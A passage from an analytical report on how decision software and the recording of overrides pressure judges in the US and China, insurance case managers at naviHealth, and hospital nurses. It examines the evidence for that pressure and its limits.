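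The effect of more agreement also depends on how judges were departing from the tool before. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that judges who followed recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. Reoffending rates did not differ between the two groups of defendants. In courts like these, where judges depart from the tool mainly by being harsher, pressure to agree could get many people out of jail with little added risk to public safety, provided it applied to recommendations to release.

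Uniform pressure would also suppress overrides by the most accurate 10% of judges, about six of the 62. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that people give up their least certain overrides first, so the loss might be small if these judges were also the most confident. But the freelancers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, yet one may be just as sure of a decision based on an out-of-state address as a better judge is of one based on a defendant's mental health.

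A court that wanted to exempt its best judges from the pressure would struggle to identify them, because they do not differ clearly from other judges in agreement rate, experience or political party. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, collected over more than three years, the study's estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show who was good. The researchers suggest teaching all judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. This would aim to improve overrides without making them less frequent.

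## Chinese judges whose rulings trigger deviation alerts

In some Chinese courts, software compares a judge's draft ruling with earlier judgments and sends an alert if they differ too much. The judge may then have to explain the difference to court leaders (the president, vice-presidents and division heads), sometimes before the judgment can be issued. These leaders influence the judge's pay and promotion. The American bail judges instead feared voters, who mostly heard about a decision after it had gone wrong.

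The evidence comes from official descriptions of the software, fieldwork in courts, and figures on prosecutors' sentencing proposals. None of it measures judges' stress, effort or sense of autonomy, or shows how often judges change a draft after an alert.

### From a search for similar cases to an alert

Senior judges used to approve their junior colleagues' judgments before the court issued them. This gave outsiders a way to influence a case through the judge's superiors. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2015), China's top court, then adopted the principle that those who hear a case decide it and answer for the decision. Court leaders could no longer sign off on judgments in cases they had not heard.

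According to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, the top court then worried that judges would apply different standards, as had already happened in some courts that ended prior approval early. To address this, it had judges compare their cases with similar ones.

The process starts with a search for earlier cases. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2020), national guidance requires this search in certain situations, including when the legal rule is unclear, when a case is going to a meeting of senior judges, and when a court leader asks for it. Judges look first at Guiding Cases, which the top court selects, and then at other model cases and the judgments of higher courts and their own court. They should follow a Guiding Case unless newer law conflicts with it, but they only have to consider the others. A judge can therefore lawfully depart from most of the judgments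 a search finds.

Software does much of the searching for similar cases. *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) describes Faxin, a national system that reads a case's digital files, identifies the facts and the points in dispute, and suggests matching cases and laws. By the end of 2021, software in 3,256 courts could suggest similar cases automatically, according to *被敞视的法官* (Fan [樊], 2024), an article on how digital systems expose judges to constant view.

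Fan describes systems that use similar past cases to predict the result and warn when a judge's draft departs from it substantially. The Diplomat reported in 2019 that such warnings went to the judge's superiors and mainly concerned criminal sentences. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) says the judge must then justify the difference to court leaders before going ahead.

In a hypothetical case, similar thefts have led to sentences of 8 to 14 months. A judge drafts a sentence of 5 months because the defendant returned everything and cares for a sick parent. The software flags the draft, and the judge has to explain it to the division head. A colleague who gave 10 months without reading about the parent would not have to explain the sentence.

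### What the Jiangxi and Yibin platforms record

Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, studied two platforms for supervising judges, one from the high court of Jiangxi province and one from the intermediate court of Yibin city. He used official reports that present the platforms as models for other courts. These reports show how court officials wanted supervision to work, but he did not study how judges behaved when using the platforms.

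Both platforms look for four types of sensitive case:

- group disputes that could threaten social stability
- difficult cases with a large effect on society
- cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one
- cases in which someone has reported misconduct by the judge

Only the third type resembles a deviation alert. The others concern the subject of the case or the judge's conduct, so a judge can come under supervision without departing from any earlier ruling.

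When the Jiangxi platform flags a case, a court leader must choose a supervisory measure on the platform, which records the choice. A higher court can use the data to evaluate the judge and the leader. The Yibin platform records why it flagged a case, whether the leader accepted the flag, and what the leader did about it. It also records any failure to respond. If a judge misses a deadline or breaks another procedural rule, the platform can freeze the case until a leader reviews it.

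Yibin's rules do not let leaders change a ruling themselves. Leaders can attend hearings or ask for a progress report. They can also send the case to a meeting of professional judges, whose advice is not binding, or to the adjudication committee, a group of the court's senior members. National rules from 2021 also let them ask a judge to reconsider. Judges therefore keep much of their formal authority, but they may have to defend a ruling to several superiors when they use it.

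Unlike most decision logs, these platforms record the evaluator's actions as well as the professional's, which could protect judges. Research that Papagianneas cites found that court leaders avoided registering their interventions, partly because a record could lead to an investigation. A leader who wants a favour for a friend may hesitate to intervene if the platform records every step, though it would not capture a private conversation.

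The Jiangxi report admits that some local courts made little use of the platform. It also says that lower-court judges were reluctant to object through it when a higher court changed their rulings, and that higher-court judges disliked such objections.

### A presumption against independent reasoning

Luo drew on fieldwork and documents to describe how similar-case searches and alerts affect judges' work. Judges may depart from earlier rulings but must justify doing so to court leaders, while they don't have to defend rulings that match earlier ones. In Luo's words, the requirement to justify deviations creates "a presumption against independent reasoning".

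Luo also reports that authorities inside the courts often define which cases count as similar. This lets them influence results without instructing the judge in any particular case. If they leave out a group of lenient judgments, a lenient draft will look more unusual than it is.

Some platforms also propose corrections to a draft. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province called a system that writes whole judgments "multiple-choice justice", because it left them little room to add their own views. This is the closest evidence on how much autonomy judges feel they have, but it comes from one court and concerns automatic drafting, so it doesn't show how judges elsewhere feel about an alert on a judgment they wrote themselves.

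Luo concludes that the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning. The account is good evidence of how the procedure puts pressure on judges. It is weaker evidence of how much they give in, because Luo does not count how many judges changed their drafts or compare them with judges who received no alerts.

### Prosecutors and judges using Shanghai's 206 system

Shanghai's 206 system, which the city's high court developed with the technology company iFlytek, covers criminal cases from the police investigation to sentencing. It checks evidence, suggests similar cases and predicts sentences. According to Papagianneas, it also records every step users take and makes audio and video recordings of judges' meetings about a case.

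*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) draws on fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecution service. The prosecutors' system bases its prediction on more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Prosecutors can show the prediction to a defendant when they negotiate a guilty plea, and then propose a sentence to the judge.

Wu and Lin found that once prosecutors had seen the recommended sentence, they found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might justify a different one. They describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A prosecutor who worked alone and left no record could still anchor on the number and treat it as more authoritative than it was, so this finding is not evidence that people conform because their departures are recorded.

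Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing proposals that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of the others, a gap of 10.2 percentage points. These figures measure how often judges accepted prosecutors' proposals, not how often they followed advice that an AI tool gave them directly, so the gap doesn't establish that judges felt pressure to agree with the system.

The prosecutors may have made better proposals with AI support. Developers trained the system on past verdicts, so its predictions should resemble what judges usually decide. Judges could then accept more proposals without changing their standards.

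The two groups of cases may also have differed, for example in difficulty. Suppose judges accept 80% of proposals in simple cases and 50% in hard ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If prosecutors use AI more often in simple cases, that alone could produce the whole gap, without any pressure on judges.

| Invented mix of cases | Simple | Hard | Proposals that judges accept |
|---|---|---|---|
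| With AI support | 86% | 14% | 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 50% = 75.8% |
| Without AI support | 52% | 48% | 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 50% = 65.6% |

Wu and Lin also report that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. The system may have saved work, or the assisted cases may have been simpler. Randomly assigning similar cases to be handled with or without AI would help separate these explanations. To test for pressure on judges, researchers would also have to vary whether court leaders could see that a judge had rejected a proposal.

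Even with AI support, judges turned down almost a quarter of the proposals. Whatever pressure they felt did not make them accept everything.

### Why an alert means more where courts punish errors

The 2015 reforms gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their cases. According to Fan, judges can be held liable for deliberately breaking the law, or for gross negligence that leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. Lesser mistakes in documents, procedure, facts or law count as defects in quality. The top court's 2015 opinion also lets judges state their own views on the facts and the law, and bars anyone from pursuing them for lawful work without legal grounds. Departing from an earlier ruling is therefore not misconduct in itself.

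Routine reviews of finished cases probably affect more judges than the threat of serious discipline. Courts pay particular attention to judgments that a higher court has changed or sent back. At one suburban court, a judge loses 0.1 points for a minor flaw, 0.5 to 1 point for a major flaw, and at least 2 points for an error. Lost points can reduce the judge's annual bonus and chance of promotion. One judge wrote a wrong but similar-looking character in a plaintiff's name, which counted as a major flaw.

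In many urban courts, judges earn about one point for every 100 cases they close without a reversal. A two-point deduction for an error therefore cancels the credit for 200 cases.

When a higher court reverses a judgment, it first assesses whether the judge made a mistake, but senior members of the judge's own court make the final decision. They can conclude that the two courts merely understood the law differently. In 2021, the suburban court upheld only about 60% of the higher court's 29 findings of a flaw or error. Many judges believe that reviewers are kinder to cooperative colleagues. The leaders who receive an alert may later help decide whether the judgment was an error, which gives judges a reason to stay on good terms with them.

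Suppose a judge expects a higher court to reverse 10% of judgments that depart from similar cases and 4% of judgments that follow them. After a reversal, the judge expects reviewers to find an error in 60% of the departures but only 30% of the others. At two points per error, the average cost is

0.10 × 0.60 × 2 = 0.12 points for departing, and

0.04 × 0.30 × 2 = 0.024 points for following.

The difference of about 0.1 points equals the credit for about ten trouble-free cases. A judge with a strong reason to depart might accept this loss, but one with a slight doubt probably would not. If the court stopped deducting points for errors, the alert would burden the judge only with the time and discomfort of explaining the draft. The probabilities are invented. An alert could also make departing less risky if it prompted the judge to write better reasons that survived an appeal.

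Lifelong accountability can also make judges more independent. Papagianneas cites research that found judges resisted court leaders' interventions more after the reform, mainly because they would be blamed themselves. Fear of blame could lead a judge both to refuse a superior's private request and to avoid departing from a long line of earlier judgments.

Surveys have found that responsibility and discipline are major reasons judges leave the courts. This suggests that the system causes strain, but the surveys do not separate the strain of alerts from that of later reviews or heavy caseloads.

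### The official case for consistency

The official argument starts from the view that it is unfair for two people who commit similar thefts to get very different sentences because they had different judges. According to the Jiangxi report, inconsistent rulings also damage a court's credibility.

In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, an article on the limits of sentencing discretion, Wu Yuhao (吴, 2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Which judge heard the case explained 5 to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, and only a few departed from it markedly.

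These results support some supervision, but they also suggest that it should target patterns over many cases, which are better evidence of a judge's personal bias than a single ruling. Since the judge explains a small part of the differences in sentences, an alert about one unusual sentence may often point to an unusual case, such as that of a defendant with a sick parent. Wu Yuhao proposes looking for judges whose sentences differ markedly from their colleagues', especially across several offences, and respecting the discretion of the rest.

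Officials also present supervision as a protection against corruption. A bribed judge may have to issue a ruling that is hard to reconcile with similar cases, which an alert could expose. The old system of prior approval was open to abuse because leaders could influence judgments without leaving a clear record. In *论数字法院*, an article in favour of "digital courts", Jia (贾, 2024) supports continuous quality checks and risk warnings but insists that judges remain the decision-makers.

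Fan objects that alerts can produce consistency because judges want a good appraisal, rather than because they share an understanding of the law's purpose. Fan expects self-interested judges to use less discretion, meet the formal standards and finish more cases. Fan argues from legal theory and did not measure judges' behaviour. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor similarly suggests that the main motive for requiring similar-case searches is arguably consistency within the court administration, rather than respect for precedent.

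Conformity could also weaken the evidence that the alerts rely on. Agreement among 20 judges is a good reason to take a sentence seriously if each judge reached a similar one independently. But if 19 of them copied the first to avoid an alert, the software will show 20 matching cases that contain only one independent judgment.

The top court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature on 9 March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). A judge who accepts a bad suggestion therefore can't officially blame the algorithm, which gives judges a reason to check its suggestions. Wu and Lin nevertheless worry that prosecutors and judges will use the system as an excuse when a sentence turns out to be wrong. Zhang's position also makes a judge solely responsible for rejecting a suggestion, and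 it doesn't limit what court leaders may infer from an alert.

### Separating the software from the hierarchy

Chinese courts supervised judges closely long before they had deviation alerts. Fan's later article on court management, *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of control: limits on how judges handle a case, appraisal of finished work, and review before a judgment is issued. Alerts belong mainly to the first kind, but a judge who follows earlier rulings may be reacting to any of the three.

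The next table lists reasons a judge might change a draft after an alert. It shows which reasons would remain if the court hid the alert from its leaders, and which would remain if reviews no longer affected pay or promotion.

| Reason for changing the draft | Only the judge sees the alert | Reviews have no effect on pay or promotion |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier cases are persuasive | Remains | Remains |
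| The suggested sentence acts as an anchor | Remains | Remains |
| Explaining the draft to a leader takes time | Disappears | Remains |
| The judge worries about the leader's opinion | Disappears | Partly remains |
| The judge fears a later finding of error | Mostly remains | Disappears |

The first two reasons come from the software's suggestions, and the others depend on how the court uses the alerts or treats errors. A court could therefore keep the software and remove much of the pressure by showing alerts only to the judge. This would weaken the protection against corruption, because a dishonest judge could ignore them.

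A court president cannot read every draft, but the software can compare all of them with thousands of earlier judgments and keep the results. Papagianneas reports that Stern, Liebman and colleagues argue in *Automating Fairness?* that constant surveillance will make judges more cautious and less willing to stray from the average, but he considers the effect on judges unclear.

By official estimates, judges and panels issue more than 98% of judgments without further supervision by their superiors. This could mean that serious alerts are rare and most judges have little to fear from them. It could also mean that judges change their drafts early enough to avoid serious alerts. Judges would be under much more pressure in the second case.

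Workload is another reason for judges to accept the software's suggestions. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three per working day and 249 more than the year before. They had help from an AI system that dozens of other cities will adopt (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). A judge with so little time per case might use a suggested ruling even if nobody recorded the choice.

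Experience may matter too. The Diplomat's article reports that judges said the suggested cases often matched poorly, and that experienced judges did not need them, while inexperienced ones were willing to learn from them. A new judge who follows the suggestions may be learning the job rather than giving in to pressure, although they could learn the wrong lesson from a poorly matched case.

Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If courts recorded that opinion, researchers could count how many drafts judges changed after an alert. They could then compare courts where leaders receive the alerts with similar courts where only the judge does.

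## Insurance case managers with a 1 percent target

Case managers at naviHealth, an American company that manages rehabilitation care for health insurers, had a target for how closely patients' stays should match an algorithm's forecast. naviHealth added up the days across many patients, unlike the alerts in Chinese courts, which concerned single rulings. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They obtained documents that set the target, and former staff told them about conflict, distress and fear of dismissal. Nobody measured stress, effort or felt autonomy, so the only evidence is what staff told reporters or wrote to one another.

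### How the forecast entered the decision

The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Some of them needed rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compared each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients to estimate how many days of rehabilitation the patient would need. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Humana and several regional insurers also used its services.

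Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, are nurses and therapists. They ran the tool, followed the patient's progress and collected the records. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from company staff, they may approve further care but may not deny it. If they can't establish that a patient still qualifies, a physician decides. Overriding the tool usually means the insurer keeps paying after the predicted date.

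The forecast also affected when case managers reviewed a patient. The company said in sworn statements that case managers use the tool to help choose review dates, but set the schedule on their own clinical judgment. STAT reported that naviHealth directed them to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the tool predicted.

### Documents, former staff and lawsuits

The existence of the target is better supported than the claims about how managers enforced it.

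| Claim | Main evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days | A document listing a case manager's goals, and a staff presentation | The target uses company-wide data and is one of several measures |
| Missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal | Former case managers | Supervisors look into the reasons and do not judge anyone on this measure alone |
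| Physicians refused longer stays for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics | Internal staff messages from 2021 | A senior manager was not aware of the complaints |
| Most requests for longer stays failed | Three former case managers | Physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient |
| The company does not permit staff to depart from the forecast | Allegations in a lawsuit | The tool is a guide and does not decide coverage |

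The presentation also gave monthly staff results. The case managers it covered met the target early in 2023 but went slightly over it in the summer. They could therefore miss it at least some of the time, although the figures do not show what happened to them afterwards.

### What 1% allows on a stay of 16.6 days

In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from that month, she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The denial came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so the 1% target did not cause it, but a 1% margin on her forecast would have been only about four hours.

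One percent of 16.6 days is about four hours. But naviHealth applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group, so one patient could stay longer if others left early. If a case manager has ten patients with forecasts of 16.6 days each, or 166 days in total, the 2023 target allows fewer than 1.7 extra days among all ten. The 2022 target of 3% would have allowed almost five.

| What happens, if all other stays match the forecast | Total above forecast | 2022 target (under 3%) | 2023 target (under 1%) |
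|---|---|---|---|
| One patient stays one extra day | 0.6% | Met | Met |
| One patient stays three extra days | 1.8% | Met | Missed |
| One patient stays seven extra days | 4.2% | Missed | Missed |
| One stays seven extra days, and three others leave two days early | 0.6% | Met | Met |

A case manager who thinks one patient needs another week can therefore meet the target only if other patients leave early. Three extra weeks for a patient like Walter would use up the allowance for about 127 patients with the same forecast.

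A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as needed would still often miss the target by chance. One case manager who spoke to STAT had 27 patients, which at 16.6 days each would mean about 50 departures a month. If the forecasts were right on average, but the time patients needed varied around them with a standard deviation of eight days, the total days of care for a month's departures would be more than 1% above the forecast about 44% of the time. The case manager could reliably meet the target only by making patients' stays fit the forecast.

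The target may not have tightened as much as the change from 3% to 1% suggests. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If one of the ten patients went back to hospital after four days, and the company counted this as 12.6 days below the forecast, the other nine could stay about 14 days over their forecasts in total. If the 2022 target excluded short stays, those nine could have stayed only about 4.5 days over in total. Counting short stays would make the target easier to meet, partly because some patients had become sicker and returned to hospital.

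### How an estimate became an instruction

Several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand what patients needed. One supported its use because most people want to go home, where they have a lower risk of infection. A forecast can also give staff time to arrange home care or have a ramp installed. The former employees complained that after UnitedHealth bought the company, managers treated the predicted date as a deadline staff had to meet.

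Case managers could still approve or recommend a longer stay. But approving more care is the only coverage decision they can make alone, and each approval that takes a patient past the predicted date adds to the total their managers judge them by. UnitedHealth Group says that physicians' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. If so, the pressure from the target falls on case managers, before a case reaches a physician who can deny it.

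Former staff also said that their managers questioned them when they departed from the forecast and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. According to a training document, if a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, case managers were to say that the forecast came from similar patients nationwide and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. It could do that, but it also makes the forecast the default and leaves the nurse to prove that the patient is an exception.

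Like an agreement rate, the total does not show whether a departure from the tool was right. Patients could appeal to an outside contractor when the insurer stopped paying. A successful appeal suggests that the patient needed more time than the insurer had allowed, but it also lengthens the stay. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients made them. Case managers could therefore be questioned about a patient's successful appeal even when they, too, had disagreed with the insurer's decision.

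The 1% target left case managers free to approve longer stays but gave them a reason not to. A different set of rules took some decisions away from staff. Until November 2023, the clinicians who reviewed requests for rehabilitation before it began could not approve it for most people who already lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to a physician, who usually refused, according to one current and one former employee. The company disputed this and said that the cases were complex. On 8 November it told the reviewers that they could use more discretion. One employee told STAT that the old rules had tied their hands.

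### Conflict and distress

In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that physicians were refusing longer stays the staff had recommended. Two of the patients they mentioned still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". These refusals are evidence of conflict over clinical judgment, but the 1% target can't have caused them because it came later.

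Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the work put her in a moral crisis. Patients and nursing home managers knew that her arrival meant payment might soon end, and some relatives screamed at her. She said naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing several goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late, which she blamed on the number of patients she had to see.

Another former employee was upset at being part of a system for "grinding out savings". In these accounts, staff were distressed mainly by what they believed they were doing to patients, along with heavy caseloads and angry families. Few of the complaints were about being recorded, although managers logged and audited staff conversations. Researchers using a questionnaire about monitoring might have missed much of this strain, or wrongly attributed it to the log.

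Some staff also distanced themselves from the decisions. Lynch got used to telling families that she was just a messenger, and an employee who phoned nursing homes with refusals said, "It's what they're making us do." This fits Thiel and colleagues' finding that monitored people shift responsibility onto whoever oversees them. But these employees were partly right that the decisions weren't theirs, since a physician made the final decision to refuse payment.

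### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that the company evaluates care coordinators directly on how closely they follow nH Predict, and disciplines or fires those who depart from it. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to refuse care. In 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

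UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't refuse care, but the magistrate judge disagreed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. The order explicitly postpones the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

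In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients as a class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

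The Kentucky case against Humana is at a similar stage. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reports that a judge refused in August 2025 to dismiss the entire case, because the claims largely concern whether the insurance contract allowed the use of AI. The plaintiffs had still not asked to represent a class when the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) addressed the timetable in July 2026.

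*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Humana worked with naviHealth to set the 1% target. It cites STAT's article about UnitedHealth for this, so it adds no independent evidence. It also alleges that naviHealth staff earn bonuses if their patients' stays are shorter than a "budget" of days. The plaintiffs make this second claim only "upon information and belief", which means that they have yet to prove it. Such bonuses would penalise overrides much as the managers in Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam's experiment did.

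### What Medicare's rules require

KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes federal rules that took effect in January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and may not rely on an algorithm that doesn't account for them. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. The agency that runs Medicare said it would audit insurers and could fine them or stop them from enrolling new members.

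The agency also told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end payment because of the prediction alone. UnitedHealth said its practices were already consistent with the new rules.

These requirements apply to the decision to refuse care and do not directly address the targets of the staff who prepare the case. Even if a physician examined every file properly, case managers could still stop requesting longer stays. Auditors who looked only at refusals would miss this. They would also need to know how often case managers made these requests, and whether they made fewer as the target tightened.

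### Separating the target from the recording

The documents and interviews are good evidence that an employer can let professionals keep their authority and still give them strong reasons not to use it, but they don't show how much less the case managers used theirs. STAT spoke to a handful of current and former staff at a company that had about 2,000 coordinators and similar reviewers by 2026, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. No one has published how often case managers requested longer stays before and after the target, or compared them with colleagues who used the same tool without a target.

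The plaintiffs cite a Senate report in which UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. This rise can't show the effect of the 1% target, which dates from 2023. It also can't be attributed to nH Predict alone, because the figures include rehabilitation hospitals and other facilities where the company says it does not use the tool, and because training, staffing and management changed during the same period.

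The algorithm and the recording of overrides might also have contributed little to the pressure. A rule that every patient should leave within 17 days would give case managers the same reason to refuse extra time, even without a forecast. And naviHealth could have recorded every departure from nH Predict but used the data only to improve the tool. To separate these effects, the company would have to randomly assign similar case managers to work with the target, with a log that managers could read but no target, or with neither.

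The personnel documents in the Minnesota case could show whether staff who missed the target were disciplined more often than those who met it. But a UnitedHealth manager said in a sworn statement that personnel records do not include managers' notes, and that the codes for a dismissal may give little more detail than "involuntary". The files may therefore not show whether anyone was dismissed for missing the target.

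## Nurses and doctors who disagree with clinical software

Nurses who disagree with a hospital's software rarely have a numerical target like the one at naviHealth. But they may need a doctor's approval to override the software, and may fear discipline if they turn out to be wrong. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, union surveys and doctors' questions to a legal helpline. Many nurses describe distress, but none of this research compares their stress, effort or sense of autonomy with that of nurses whose overrides aren't recorded.

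### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Many hospitals use software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises what Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert for a patient with leukaemia. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, that only a doctor could approve an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for the test, which was negative. The blood draw added to his costs and could have exposed him to infection.

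UC Davis disputed this account of its rules, saying it recommends but does not require the protocol. It said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care, and that nurses who strongly disagree with an alert should use their judgment and contact the doctor.

In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees with the software has to speak to a doctor before going against it, while one who agrees can draw the blood straight away. The dispute is mainly about what happens to a nurse who is wrong. A lenient policy will reassure nurses only if they know about it and believe it.

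The negative test does not prove that Beebe should have ignored the alert. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or about 30%, are correct, so nurses will often have good reason to doubt them. But a 30% chance of sepsis easily justifies a blood test. Because Beebe knew about the leukaemia, she may have had reason to put her patient's risk much lower than 30%, but one negative result can't show how much lower it was.

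Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, refused to follow an alert from the hospital's system about an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to give the woman intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were struggling, and warned that her lungs could fill with fluid. The charge nurse cited the alert and insisted. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

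Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, and he may not have disagreed with the software's prediction. The woman could have had sepsis and still been harmed by the fluids. In a decision log that stored only "overridden", this would look like a disagreement about sepsis. The log might also attribute the override to the doctor, who gave the new order, and omit the nurse who had argued for it.

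The charge nurse, not the software, gave Hart the order, and his refusal looked like defiance of a colleague. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports rather than replaces its staff's judgment. Scientific American does not report that Hart faced any discipline.

### Moral distress and workload

Beebe told the Journal that she feels moral distress "when I know the right thing to do and I can't do it". Moral distress is the strain of being unable to do what one believes is right, often because of a rule or a superior. Amber Lynch, the naviHealth case manager who spoke of a moral crisis, described something similar.

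This kind of stress is different from having too much work. A nurse with one patient and a free afternoon could still be upset at having to draw a blood sample for no good reason, even though it takes only a few minutes. Permission to skip the test would help her, despite saving little time, while hiring more nurses would not.

Other nurses complain mainly about workload. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser said its monitoring tools support clinicians and that it tests them rigorously. A better tool or more staff would ease this problem, even if nurses had no more power to override alerts. But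 a nurse can face both kinds of stress at once, for instance when she has to leave a very sick patient to check an alert she thinks is false.

An agreement rate can't show moral distress and could even be misleading about it, because a nurse who follows an alert against her own judgment is recorded as agreeing. A ward where nurses followed every alert, including those they doubted, would have the same 100% agreement rate as a ward where they found every alert convincing. Recording each nurse's first judgment as well could show the difference between the two wards.

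Moral distress is also poor evidence that the software was wrong, because it depends on how sure the nurse feels. A nurse who is confident but mistaken may suffer as much as one who is right. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, has noticed with concern that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, according to Becker's Hospital Review. These nurses may follow a bad alert without any distress, and their agreement would not show whether they feared discipline.

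### Telephone nurses at Kaiser Permanente

In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses described advising patients by telephone for the health care company Kaiser Permanente. They said that managers criticised nurses who often spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time affected their monthly performance scores. They also said that software made daily predictions about whether they were being unproductive.

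One of the nurses, Pa Vue, has represented colleagues in performance meetings for their union, the California Nurses Association. She said she had seen nurses get lower scores for going against software recommendations based on their professional opinion, or for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor. Her own score once fell because she repeated advice to a patient whose unusual symptoms made her worry about a heart problem.

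Kaiser said it does not use average call time to assess performance or enforce limits on calls, and that people review and oversee any tools it uses in its call centres. It would not give details of its AI systems or say whether it uses them to evaluate nurses. Its published reply did not address Vue's claim about software recommendations.

If Vue is right, Kaiser left nurses free to override the software but marked them down for doing so. But this is one person's account of other people's scores, without documents or figures, and the union was about to negotiate a contract in which AI was likely to be an issue. It is also unclear how much of each deduction was for the override, because a call in which a nurse rejects the software's recommendation may also be longer or end with an appointment that no doctor approved. Independent clinicians could help settle this by rating recordings of similar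 calls without knowing what the software had recommended. If nurses who overrode the software had lower scores from Kaiser than colleagues whose calls were equally good, Vue's explanation would be much stronger.

The nurses seldom learn what happens to a patient after the call, so they can't easily prove that an override was right. In 2024 the news site CalMatters asked a state regulator for patients' complaints about Kaiser's call times and found none. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that short calls do no harm, because patients may not know that a nurse had more to tell them.

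The clearest account of monitoring changing a nurse's behaviour concerns recorded calls rather than overrides. A nurse who asked to remain anonymous was talking to an elderly woman who had just been diagnosed with terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back because she feared a lower score and a reprimand. She also said she no longer uses humour to help patients because she knows that Kaiser records the calls.

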